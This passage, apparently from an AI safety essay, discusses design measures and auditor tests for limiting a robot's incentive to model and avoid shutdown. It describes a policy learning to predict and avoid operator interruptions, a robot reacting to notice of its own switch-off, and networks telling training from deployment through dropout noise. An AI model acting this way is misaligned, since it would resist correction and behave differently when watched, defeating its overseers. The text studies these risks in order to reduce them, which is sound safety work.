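A variable becomes useful to the robot only if it changes, affects which action is best, and has that effect within the period for which the robot gets credit. Designers can intervene on each of these conditions.

One option is to use short horizons. If the robot gets credit for only one job at a time, it has no reason to plan around next week's repairs, but something else has to decide when it charges. Suppose its battery holds 100 watt-hours, a job uses at most 50 and the trip to the charger uses 15. A simple rule that is always safe is to send the robot to charge whenever it has less than 65 watt-hours left. If most jobs use only 20, the robot does two jobs per charge under this rule, while a robot that could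 predict its own energy use would do four.

A controller doesn't need to track wear if the robot's body is kept in the same condition. Suppose each command tells the robot's hand to move the whole remaining distance to a target 10 centimetres away. If technicians replace the motors before their strength has drifted by more than 5 per cent, two commands bring the hand to within a quarter of a millimetre of the target. With motors at half strength, the same rule needs seven commands to get within a millimetre. The main cost of this upkeep is spare parts and labour, but the robot also cannot adapt to an unfamiliar tool.

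Engineers can also supply the body model as a separate list of lengths, masses and motor strengths. The policy then has less need to learn these facts, and an auditor can read the list. But someone has to remeasure the robot whenever it changes, and the policy may still learn useful facts that the list omits.

A separate system can handle faults by stopping the robot and calling a technician, so the main policy never has to reason about damage. But if a stuck wrist rules out only a third of the robot's jobs, the other two thirds also have to wait for the technician. The policy may also learn to predict the interruptions, as in the control room example. Designers can reduce this incentive by leaving interrupted attempts out of the score. The short route then scores 95 per cent and the long one 80, so training favours the short route. The robot does not avoid its operators, but the pump restarts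 on about 67 per cent of days instead of 80.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests a related division of labour, in which Scientist AI checks the actions a narrow agent proposes. The narrow agent could then do without a model of people, although the checker would need one to predict harm. The combined system would still contain the knowledge the designers kept out of the agent, but it would be in the checker, which has no goals if the design works.

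### How an auditor could check

An auditor could adapt the procedure of Richens and colleagues, using the sticking drawer to measure how the robot treats the risk of being stopped. The robot chooses whether to try to open the drawer more than k times in ten pushes or to try to get past the control room. The drawer opens more than five times with probability 0.85 and more than six times with probability 0.65. A robot that chooses the drawer for k = 5 and the control room for k = 6 behaves as if its chance of getting past were between 65 and 85 per cent. If it makes the same choices for a room where nobody ever stops it, those choices are no evidence that it distinguishes the two rooms.

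This test works only for goals the robot can accept, and a domain-restricted robot may not accept this one. Even if it does, the test cannot prove that the robot lacks information the test doesn't require. An auditor could also probe the network for battery age or the time of the next reset, and overwrite what the probe finds.

If a system accepts text, an auditor could test it for the special "me" that Byrnes wanted to leave out. The auditor would tell robot 7 that operators will switch off robot 7 at noon, then repeat the test with a message naming robot 8, which has no part in the task. If robot 7 changes its plans only in the first case, it has connected the name with its own future actions. It may need such a connection to receive orders, so the auditor would also have to find out what else depends on that connection. Nobody appears to have validated this combination of tests on a domain-restricted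 robot.

Withholding documents about AI may not be enough, because a network might detect training from its own activity. Engineers often switch off random parts of a network during training, a method called dropout, and sometimes add a different kind of noise when the network is in use. LawZero discusses the possibility that this difference could signal training, whatever data the network receives. An auditor could check whether a probe can tell training and use apart, and engineers could remove this clue by using the same kind of noise in both, though this might reduce accuracy.
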